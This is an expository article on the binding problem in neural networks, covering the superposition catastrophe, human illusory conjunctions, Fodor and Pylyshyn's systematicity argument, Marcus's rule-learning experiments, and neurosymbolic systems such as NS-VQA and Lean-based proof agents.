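# The Binding Problem in Neural Networks

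## What the binding problem is

Binding means representing which features belong to the same entity, or which entity fills which role. The binding problem is the question of how a system can do this when it processes the features of things separately. For example, a neural network that detects red, blue, a square and a circle must also represent whether the square is red or blue. A network that processes the words "Mary", "loves" and "John" must also represent who loves whom.

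The term "binding problem" comes from neuroscience, where it refers to a gap in scientists' understanding of the brain. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued that in artificial networks it is a limitation of the systems themselves, and the root cause of their failure to generalize as people do. Others have concluded from the same problem that thought requires symbols, that networks need special machinery, or that ordinary training is enough.

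### Units, weights and shared patterns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activation raises or lowers another's. A typical unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights gradually over many examples, while the activations change with every input. A list of the activations of a group of units is called an activation vector. After training, the weights are fixed, so anything the network represents about the current scene has to be in these vectors.

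Most networks use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit is part of many patterns. Sharing units lets the network apply whatever it learns about the "red" unit to every red thing, but it also causes the binding problem.

Take four units, for red, blue, square and circle, in that order. A red square is (1,0,1,0) and a blue circle is (0,1,0,1). If both are in view and their patterns add, the result is

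$$(1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).$$

A blue square is (0,1,1,0) and a red circle is (1,0,0,1), and their sum is

$$(0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).$$

The two scenes produce the same vector. Every later layer computes its output from that vector, so none can respond differently to the two scenes, whatever its size or training. In 1986 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the superposition catastrophe. When the patterns of several items are active in the same units at once, information about which features belong to which item is lost. This happens in any code where each unit responds only to the presence of its own feature somewhere in the scene, even if the code doesn't use addition.

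The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects and attributes. If a scene holds $n$ objects with $k$ attributes each, and no two objects share a value, then $(n!)^{k-1}$ scenes have the same sum. This is because, with the objects identified by shape, each of the other $k-1$ attributes can be assigned to them in $n!$ ways. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (Velik, 2012) gives an example with six neurons, for triangle, square, yellow, blue, upper and lower. A yellow triangle above a blue square activates all six, and so do three other scenes. With three objects and five attributes, 1,296 scenes have the same sum. Objects that share features create a further ambiguity, because two red squares add up to (2,0,2,0), which could also be one red square at double strength.

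### One unit for every combination

One way to remove the ambiguity is to give the network separate units for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The first scene is then (1,0,0,1) and the second is (0,1,1,0). A code with a separate unit or pattern for each combination of features is a conjunctive code. The original four-unit scheme is a compositional code, since it reuses the same feature pattern in every item that has the feature.

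A compositional code uses one unit for each attribute value, while a conjunctive code uses one for each combination of values. With two colours and two shapes, both codes need four units. With five attributes of ten values each, the compositional code needs 5 × 10 = 50 units and the conjunctive code needs 10⁵ = 100,000. Adding a sixth attribute of ten values raises these totals to 60 and 1,000,000.

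The effect on learning may matter more. The weights leading out of the "red square" unit are separate from those leading out of the "red circle" unit, so a network that learns to avoid red squares has learned nothing about red circles. If purple triangles never appeared in training, the "purple triangle" unit still has its initial outgoing weights. Greff and colleagues add that features specific to each object lack a common format, which makes objects hard to compare.

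Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about whether the brain has "grandmother cells", each tuned to one particular object. Velik lists the standard objections. Learning the necessary connections would require examples of every object at every size, rotation and position, genes could hardly encode the connections in advance, and many cells would stay silent for years until their pattern recurred. She also reports that Ghose and Maunsell calculated how many neurons the visual cortex would need to represent every distinguishable percept and concluded that the combinatorial explosion is not really a problem. Their calculation answers the objection about numbers but does not explain how experience with one combination could help with another.

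One compromise is to have units only for pairs of features, which takes 1,000 units in the five-attribute case (ten pairs of attributes, with a hundred value pairs each). These units can distinguish many scenes, but not all. For example, if there are three attributes with values 0 and 1, the four objects 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain exactly the same pairs as the four objects 111, 100, 010 and 001, so pair units respond identically to both sets.

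### Objects, roles and variables

The binding problem extends beyond the standard example of colours and shapes. Greff and colleagues list perceptual cases such as picking one voice out of a crowd, following a moving object through time and linking a sound to a sight. They also list cognitive cases such as variable binding, the temporary assignment of a value or entity to a role or placeholder.

Representing sentences also requires binding. A network with one unit each for Mary, John and loves represents "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" by the same vector, (1,1,1). Adding units for the roles of lover and beloved does not help, because each sentence activates both. The roles are positions in a structure, and Mary and John are the fillers that occupy them. Formally, this is the colour-and-shape problem again, with "lover" in place of "red" and "Mary" in place of "square".

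Language and reasoning require more than vision does. A listener must be able to bind a role to a name they have just heard for the first time, and undo that binding when the sentence ends. A filler can itself be a structure, as in "Sue thinks that Mary loves John", where "Mary loves John" fills one role. A rule such as "if x loves y, then y is loved by x" must work for any x and y. Classicists, who hold that thought requires symbols with constituent structure and rules that act on that structure, based an influential argument on the observation that anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary.

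Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem in neural networks into segregation, representation and composition. Segregation splits raw input, such as the pixels of an image, into meaningful entities. Representation keeps the information about those entities separate once the network has formed them. Composition relates the entities to one another so that the network can infer, predict and act. The superposition catastrophe is a failure of representation, but a network can fail at any of the three. For example, a network that keeps two objects perfectly separate may still be unable to apply a relation such as "larger than" to a pair it has never encountered.

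Some writers also use "binding problem" for the question of why a person has one experience and not a scatter of separate sensations. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* recounts how Feldman, in a review of the field, separated visual feature binding and variable binding from the coordination of brain activity and from this subjective unity of perception. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* calls the perceptual and cognitive problems functional because they concern whether pieces of information that the brain processes separately get connected in a useful way. An experimenter can test whether a network reports the right colour for the square without taking a view on whether the network has experiences. None of the arguments about networks here depend on how the unity of consciousness is explained.

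### From perceptrons to connectionism

Greff and colleagues credit the first statement of the problem for neural networks to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961) by Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network. His example has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half could fire whenever the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. This works when there is only one object. But if a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half, the output neuron fires wrongly, because the triangle activates "upper" and the square activates "square".

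Brain theorists then took up the problem. In 1974, Peter Milner proposed, in a model of how the visual system recognizes shapes, that neurons for the features of one object fire in synchrony. Von der Malsburg (1981) stated the problem more generally in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, writing that conventional brain theory had no way to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. His solution also relied on the timing of neural activity. In *The What and Why of Binding* (1999), he named Legéndy (1970) and Milner as forerunners and said the idea had been largely ignored for many years.

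During the 1980s the question reached connectionism, which tries to explain thought using networks of simple units with learned connection strengths. The main concern there became language and reasoning, and critics such as Jerry Fodor repeatedly criticised networks over variable binding. Some connectionists accepted that the difficulty was real. In 1993 Hummel and Holyoak wrote of an "inherent tradeoff between distributed representations and systematic bindings" (quoted by Greff and colleagues).

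### When people bind wrongly

Psychologists meanwhile found that human vision sometimes makes the error the four-unit example predicts. The theory behind the experiments came from Treisman and Gelade (1980). *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* proposed that separate visual systems register features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Combining these features requires focused attention, the "glue" in Treisman and Gelade's metaphor, which moves from one location to the next and joins the features present at each into one object.

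The theory predicts that people must check items one at a time when no single feature identifies the target. In one test, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, in displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. Search time rose linearly, by about 60 milliseconds per letter. The slope when a target was present was 0.43 of the slope when it was absent. This is close to the expected ratio of one half, since people who stop when they find the target check half the letters on average. When the same people looked for either a blue letter or an S among the same distractors, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds on trials with a target. Treisman later acknowledged, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, that people find some combinations, such as colour with size, much faster than 60 milliseconds per item, perhaps because they can dismiss a whole set of distractors at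 once.

If attention binds features together, overloading it should leave features unbound. Treisman and Schmidt tested this in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982, reprinted 2012). They flashed a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end, for about 200 milliseconds according to Treisman's later account. Viewers had to report the digits first, which kept their attention spread out, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. On about a third of trials, they reported an illusory conjunction, which is a letter from the display in the colour of a different letter. They reported correct pairings only slightly more often.

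A second task in the same study addressed the possibility that viewers simply misperceived a colour now and then. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) gives its design and figures. Viewers reported the digits and then said whether a particular target, such as a red N, was among three letters. Some displays had no red N but contained both of its features, such as a green N, a red X and a blue S. Others contained only one, such as a green N, a brown X and a blue S, so a false "yes" required seeing red where there was none.

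| Display | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Target present | 0.68 |
| Target absent, both features present in different letters | 0.35 |
| Target absent, only one feature present | 0.22 |

The 0.22 measures misperception and guessing. The additional 13 percentage points in the middle row are the evidence for binding errors, in which viewers had the right features but combined them wrongly. A network holding (1,1,1,1) would also have the right features and could combine them wrongly.

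However, features do not combine entirely freely. Prinzmetal showed twelve people rows of circles, with a line in two of the circles, and asked whether the display contained a plus sign. When one line was vertical and the other horizontal, people reported a nonexistent plus on 22% of trials if the lines were in the same row and on 15% if they were in different rows, even though the lines were equally far apart. So some grouping of the scene already influences which features get joined, which would be surprising if only location mattered.

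Researchers dispute the role of attention. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that, along with attention, the 1982 study had varied how long the display lasted, how uncertain its location was and how soon people reported. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues instead that identifying digits and letters together is too complex to do at once. It also warns against making much of the mispaired features, since the experimenters tuned the exposure time until the task was hard but possible. A more radical view, prompted by neurons that respond jointly to several features, is that vision has no binding problem. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* replies that people do see wrong combinations of colour and movement, and that any account of vision has to explain them.

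### Attention as an operation in networks

In machine learning, "attention" means something different from Treisman's moving focus. It is an operation that mixes vectors, weighting each by how well its key matches a query. Vaswani and colleagues made it the core of the transformer, the network design they introduced in 2017 and the basis of most language models since. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a separate vector $x_i$ for each. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The output for token $i$ is then

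$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key match. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Two tokens with scaled scores of 2 and 0, for instance, get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.

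Greff and colleagues trace the binding problem to the architecture and trained weights of regular networks, which largely fix the routes that information takes. With attention, the network computes the weights $a_{ij}$ anew for each input, so the routes can change. In "a red square and a blue circle", the token for "square" can draw mostly on "red", and in "a blue square and a red circle" it can draw mostly on "blue". This requires information about word order, since the two phrases contain the same words. The formula does not guarantee that training will find suitable weights. If the weights are all equal, $o_i$ is the plain average of the values, and the colours and shapes are superposed again.

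## The case that thought requires symbols

The best-known argument that networks cannot explain thought comes from Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Thought is arguably also productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle to how many different thoughts a person can have.
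2. Thought has these properties because mental representations have constituents, which are parts with meanings of their own, and because mental processes respond to how the parts fit together.
3. Networks as such have no constituents. The only basic relation between their nodes is that one excites or inhibits another.
4. Networks therefore cannot explain thought. At best, they describe how the brain implements a symbol system.

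Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that the brain is a network of neurons and that connectionists, like them, believe in mental representations. Their argument concerns the cognitive level, the level at which a system's states represent things in the world.

### Expressions and their parts

The expression loves(a, b), where a stands for Mary and b for John, has three parts: the relation "loves" and the two names. Each part is a symbol that means the same thing wherever it occurs. The position of each name binds it to a role, with the lover always first, so loves(b, a) has the same parts but means that John loves Mary. Whole expressions can be parts too, as in thinks(c, loves(a, b)), where c stands for Sue.

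A machine can draw inferences from such expressions by their form alone. In logic, R(x, y) implies ∃z R(z, y), which means that something bears the relation R to y. To apply this rule, the machine copies the expression, replaces whatever is in first position with the variable z, and writes ∃z in front. From loves(a, b) it gets ∃z loves(z, b), or "someone loves John". Nothing in the rule is specific to love or Mary, so it also works for a name the machine has never processed. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) derives "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" in the same way.

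Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from A&B ("A and B"). Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the symbolic machine's tape, the machine writes P. This rule covers A&B, C&D and (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F). The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels help people read the diagram but don't affect how activation flows. No part of the "A&B" node represents A, and inferring C from C&D takes another pair of nodes and another connection.

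In their view, distributed representations do not change this. A pattern over a hundred units has parts, but those parts are constituents only if they have meanings that determine the meaning of the whole. A unit for "has a handle" in a network's code for "cup" is not a constituent either. It reflects part of what "cup" means, much as a definition does, whereas "Mary" is literally a part of "John loves Mary".

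### Productivity and systematicity

The argument from productivity is the older one, familiar from Noam Chomsky's work on language. People have finite brains, yet they can easily follow a sentence about "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and a speaker could keep adding clauses to it. A finite stock of words, with rules for combining them, would explain this. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can get more memory while its program stays the same, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections, which are its program.

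The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have such an unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that limited memory explains the difficulty, and that people often do better with more time or pencil and paper. But they concede that an opponent can refuse to set human limits aside, so they rest their case on systematicity, which does not depend on unlimited abilities.

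Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by comparing knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. One would expect this if sentences are structures built from words and phrases, because the two sentences have the same parts and the same construction. If each sentence were a single unstructured item, understanding one would help with the other no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with understanding "tree".

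Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the claim from language to thought and inference. Nobody infers P from P&Q&R but fails to infer P from P&Q, and nobody's ability to make such inferences depends on which day they learned the premises. Inference also requires words and phrases to keep their meanings from one sentence to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

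### Representing roles with features

The obvious reply is to give a network units for fillers in roles. "John loves Mary" would then activate the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn show that this fails as soon as someone has two thoughts at once. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally activates

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}.

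The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary activates the same set. Nothing in the code shows whether Mary is loved or hated. This is the superposition catastrophe again, with relations in place of coloured shapes.

More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", remove this ambiguity, but a network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. Even these features cannot distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". Adding units also would not connect "John-agent" to "John-patient", so a network that has one need not have the other. If the features themselves had parts, such as John and agent, having one would imply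 having the other, but the network would then have a symbolic code.

### A language with four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas use a very small language to show what systematicity arguments require. It has two names, a and b, and one relation, R, so it has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest speaker of this language is probably a lookup table that lists all four sentences with their meanings, and it would behave perfectly systematically.

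Suppose every speaker anyone meets has all four sentences. The table does not explain this, because a table can hold any selection of them. There are 2⁴ = 16 selections, including the empty one, and only one is complete. With three names there are nine sentences and 512 selections. By contrast, a system with the symbols a, b and R and the rule "a name, then R, then a name" produces all four sentences, and leaving out bRa would require a further rule.

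Building a network that passes every behavioural test does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that networks could behave systematically. They also anticipated the suggestion that brains just happen to be networks in which every aRb node comes with a bRa node. Connectionists would then have to explain why the nodes come in pairs, and in 1988 the only known mechanism was a symbol system. The demand is reasonable, but it does not require the mechanism to be a symbol system. A learning process that reliably produced the whole set of related sentences from experience of only some of them would also explain why they occur together.

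### Variables and the identity function

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the argument into one about learning. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) argued that the mind manipulates symbols and has variables, structured representations and separate representations of individuals. A variable is a placeholder that can take any value of some type, like x in the identity function, f(x) = x, whose output is always the same as its input.

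In the chapter *Relations between Variables*, he gives an example with four-digit binary numbers. The learner sees these pairs:

| Input | Output | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 | 10 |
| 0100 | 0100 | 4 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 14 |
| 0000 | 0000 | 0 |

When Marcus asked people what the output should be for 1111, they said 1111. Few if any people would answer 1110, although it fits the examples equally well because the last digit was always 0 in training.

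A simple network does give it. Let the network have one input unit $x_j$ and one output unit $y_i$ for each digit, with $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$. After each example, a standard learning rule changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - y_i)\,x_j,$$

where $t_i$ is the correct output and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last input, $x_4$, is 0 in every example, so $\Delta w_{i4}$ is always 0 and the weights leaving that unit keep their initial values. After successful training, the input 1110 makes the last output 0. The input 1111 differs only in $x_4$, so it makes the last output $0 + w_{44}$. If $w_{44}$ started at 0.05, the network outputs 0.05 where it should output 1. Hidden layers between input and output do not solve this by themselves. The weights from the silent input still never change, and the last output unit has only ever learned to stay at 0.

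Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, described such failures as an inability to generalize outside the training space. An input can be absent from the training data and still lie inside this space, and networks often succeed on such inputs. After training on seven of the eight even numbers from 0 to 14, the network above would also get the eighth right, since every digit that can be 1 in these numbers was sometimes 1 in training. It fails on 15 because 15 turns on the unit for the last digit, which was always off in training.

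The result also depends on how the input represents the number. If a single unit carries the whole number as its activation (10, 4, 14 or 0), one connection with weight 1 computes the identity function, and 15 comes out as 15. Marcus points out that such a network can only learn functions of the form f(x) = mx + b. It could never learn a telephone directory, in which the numbers follow no pattern. With one unit per digit, a network can learn arbitrary mappings but need not learn the identity function. A designer could make it learn that function by having all four digit positions share one weight, so that whatever the network learns about the first digit also applies to the last. A computer copies a number in a similar way, by doing the same thing to every bit.

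*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) studies the same problem with words. A person who is told that AA and BB are good words and AB is a bad one would conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad. Suppose a network learns from the same examples, with a separate input unit for each letter in each position. Neither Y nor Z occurs in training, so swapping their second-position units would not change the training data. Unless the initial weights or the learning rule favour one of these units, the trained network must therefore give YY and YZ the same score.

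Marcus claims that a network that applies the identity function to every possible input implements a rule over a variable, whatever its designers call it, so he does not conclude that networks cannot represent rules. His examples are evidence against the idea that networks can replace rules, and more specifically against networks whose inputs and connections treat each digit or word separately.

The binding problem also arises when a network has to distinguish individuals of the same kind, such as two identical cups. If the network represents things only by their features, both cups have the same vector, and whatever it learns about one also applies to the other. A symbol system can call them cup₁ and cup₂, and record that cup₁ is cracked without changing what it records about cup₂.

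### Rule learning in infants

If people only generalized this way after years of schooling, rules over variables might be a late cultural addition. *Relations between Variables* also describes experiments in which Marcus and three colleagues tested infants of about seven months to check this. For two minutes, the infants heard three-syllable "sentences" from a speech synthesizer. One group heard sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the other heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". Each of the 16 sentences played three times.

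The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", used only new syllables. Half followed the pattern the infant had heard and half did not. Each sentence came from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the light. Infants tend to attend longer to what is unfamiliar, so looking longer when the pattern was different would mean they had noticed the change.

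The second experiment used syllables chosen so that infants could not identify the pattern from the sequence of speech sounds, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. The third compared AAB with ABB. Both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not tell them apart by noticing repetition alone.

| Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern | Looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
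|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, speech sounds controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB, speech sounds controlled | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

A learner that only tracks which syllable follows which could not do this, because none of the test syllables had occurred before. Marcus and his colleagues ran simulations with a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one word at a time and was then a popular model of language learning. It failed too, because it adjusted the weights for each word separately and so had learned nothing about the new ones.

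The infants clearly picked up something more abstract than particular syllables, but they may not have used rules. The syllables may have differed in loudness or pitch in ways that the controls missed. Or infants' hearing may automatically register whether a sound is the same as the one before. AAB then becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", and a statistical learner could tell these apart with any syllables. Defenders of rules can answer that detecting sameness between two arbitrary syllables is already an operation over variables. That seems right, but a built-in repetition detector is much more limited than a general ability to learn algebraic rules. A fully general ability should also work on other sounds, but in later experiments infants of about the same age failed to learn such patterns from tones, musical instruments or animal noises unless they had first heard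 the pattern in speech.

### How systematic people are

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody could plausibly deny that language is systematic, but they allowed exceptions such as idioms. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". They also admitted that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are.

Critics have found larger departures. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which a reasoner working purely by form would not do. They also report that people who have to infer and combine new rules often use heuristics, and that trained networks match the resulting mixture of answers better than purely symbolic models do. Marcus himself describes a case of limited generalization.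 When experimenters secretly altered the feedback people got for pointing at one or two places with a computer mouse, people adjusted their pointing there, but the adjustment declined rapidly with distance.

Classicists can attribute some of these findings to performance, meaning that memory, attention and habit interfere with an underlying ability. That reply is reasonable for long sentences, but using it to explain every error makes the premise impossible to test. In any case, none of these findings involves a person who can think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. They count against the claim that inference depends on form alone, but not against the basic observation about thoughts.

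The evidence is thinner for animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that an animal able to pick out a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out a triangle larger than a square. Such predictions are harder to test than they sound. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe a task in which animals seemed to grasp the relations "same" and "different". Further work showed that some of them were responding to how varied the items were, without comparing them.

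### Symbol systems with gaps

Another objection is that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas give an example with three names, a, b and c, and the relation I(x, y, z) for "x introduced y to z". If the grammar allows only a in first position, and only b or c in the other two, the system can represent I(a, b, c) but not I(b, a, c), even though it has constituents and rules that operate on them. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that neither symbols nor networks explain systematicity without extra assumptions.

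Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a grammar is more complex than the ordinary one, and that someone would have to justify the extra restriction. On this view, symbol systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default. This claim is weaker than the original because it only makes systematicity the simplest case, and what counts as simple depends on the machinery one starts with.

Steven Phillips and William Wilson wanted a stronger guarantee and looked for it in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. Their explanation relies on universal constructions, such as the product. The product of two sets A and B is the set A × B of all pairs, together with two maps that return the first and second member of a pair. Its defining property is that for any set Z with a map f to A and a map g to B, exactly one map u from Z to A × B sends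 each z in Z to the pair (f(z), g(z)).

This property rules out missing pairs. If we delete (b, a) from the four ordered pairs that can be formed from a and b, the remaining three are not a product. When Z contains a single element, which f sends to b and g sends to a, the map u would have to send that element to the missing pair. A theory that says minds form products therefore predicts that whoever can represent aRb can represent bRa. But the theory has to assume that minds form products, and a critic can ask why they do, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn asked connectionists why their networks should have complete sets of nodes.

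### "Mere" implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks might explain how brains run symbol systems. A computer is also a network of switches, yet its programs operate on symbols, and explaining the switches does not replace explaining the programs. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionists: if their theories do not explain systematicity, they are inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to one.

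Some connectionists denied that they had ever given up structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts to represent structure in networks and concluded that structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement. Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needed explaining and proposed binding roles to fillers with tensor products, a way of multiplying vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that networks lack constituents is therefore true of the networks they described, which represent a proposition as a single node or a set of unbound features, but it need not be true of every network.

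Using the word "mere" also assumes that the symbolic description leaves the network nothing to explain about the mind. Griffiths and colleagues divide the work differently, with the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Symbol systems describe the computational level (the problem a mind has to solve), and networks describe the algorithmic level (the representations and processes that solve it). If people only approximate the symbolic ideal, the network predicts where they depart from it. Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute such departures to the physical medium that realizes the symbols. But errors that depend on what people know and believe, as errors in judging validity do, look like part of cognition.

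In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) note that the 1988 argument set no limit on what networks can implement, so a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict it. A training method that reliably produced such abilities, however, would contradict the argument's main criticism. Like Goodale and Mascarenhas, Woydt and colleagues deny that the best-known candidate, a method published by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in 2023, has done this.

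Vegner and colleagues add that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a network meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would meet it. If internal constituents turned out to cause the network's behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it an implementation of a symbol system, though they would still not have explained how ordinary training produced those constituents.

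## Hybrid systems that pair networks with symbolic programs

A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system pairs a neural network, which handles perception or guesswork, with an ordinary computer program, which stores variables and applies rules to them. Engineers can build one without deciding whether the mind has symbols. The program solves the binding problem by keeping each object's properties in a separate record. If one record holds "colour: red, shape: square" and another holds "colour: blue, shape: circle", the two objects' properties cannot get mixed up.

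Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, trace hybrid systems back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks that compute simple logic. Much of the work in their survey couples networks and logic tightly. Researchers translate logical rules into a network's connections, train the network further on examples, and then extract new rules from it. Greff and colleagues describe a looser arrangement as common, in which a network learns to turn raw data into symbols and a separate program reasons with them.

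### From an image to a list of objects

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system of the looser kind, NS-VQA, to answer questions about pictures. They tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids, with questions that a program composed from 90 templates. NS-VQA has three parts:

1. The scene parser consists of two networks. One outlines each object and labels its colour, material, size and shape, and the other estimates its position and orientation.
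2. The question parser is a network that translates the English question into a short program.
3. The executor is a set of hand-written Python modules that run this program on the list of objects.

Suppose the image shows a large cube and a small sphere. The scene parser produces a list like this one, with coordinates added:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | red | metal | cube |
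| 2 | small | blue | rubber | sphere |

For "What colour is the small sphere?", the program is roughly: take the scene, keep the small things, keep the spheres, report the colour. The two filters leave only object 2, and the last module reads "blue" from its row. If the cube were blue and the sphere red, the entries in the colour column would swap and the answer would be "red". The filters treat every row alike, so they also work on combinations that never occurred in training.

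The scene parser learned from 4,000 images. The question parser first trained on 270 questions paired with correct programs, three for each template. It then trained on the rest of the training questions without programs, receiving a reward whenever the executor's answer was right. NS-VQA answered 99.8% of new questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. With 180 example programs it scored 89.5%, and with 90 it scored 74.4%.

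MAC, an attention network with no symbolic executor, reached 98.9% without any example programs, so these scores do not show that the task requires symbols. NS-VQA's clearer advantage is that anyone can read its program and check each step. An earlier system also wrote programs but ran them with a neural executor, and it tended to reach right answers through long, wrong programs. It recovered half of the true programs after training on 9,000 examples, whereas NS-VQA recovered 88% after 500.

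### Language models that write code and proofs

In newer hybrids, a language model writes the symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes Logic-LM, in which a model translates a question from English into a symbolic language and a symbolic reasoner solves the translated problem. A model can also write ordinary code for an interpreter to run. When the interpreter runs the line "total = 17 * 24", it stores 408 under the name "total" and retrieves it whenever the name appears again, so the model does not have to track the number.

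Some of the largest examples are mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. In August 2026, Claude, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

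Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents could now look up which theorem depended on which, so they relied on a symbolic system for part of their memory as well as for checking proofs.

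### What the proof checker enforces

The core of Lean is a small program, the kernel, which accepts or rejects each proof. Its treatment of variables is strict. Take "everyone loves someone" and "everyone has someone who loves them":

$$\forall x\,\exists y\;\text{loves}(x, y) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,\exists y\;\text{loves}(y, x)$$

The symbols ∀x ("for every x") and ∃y ("there is a y") are binders, which introduce variables. Carneiro (2024) explains that the kernel identifies each bound variable by a number, counting binders from the inside out. Here y is 0 and x is 1, so the first formula contains loves(1, 0) and the second contains loves(0, 1). The choice of letters doesn't matter, and each number refers to exactly one binder.

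*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, sets out the checks that matter for binding:

- A finished statement may not contain a variable without a binder.
- When a proof applies a general result to a particular case, the kernel puts the new item in every place that belongs to the variable and nowhere else. Applying "for x and y, give y + x" to 0 leaves "for y, give y + 0".
- The item must have the type that the variable requires, such as whole number or function. The official Lean reference shows the software rejecting a list of two words where the type calls for five.
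- The proof must establish the statement attached to it, apart from differences that computation removes, such as replacing a term by its definition.

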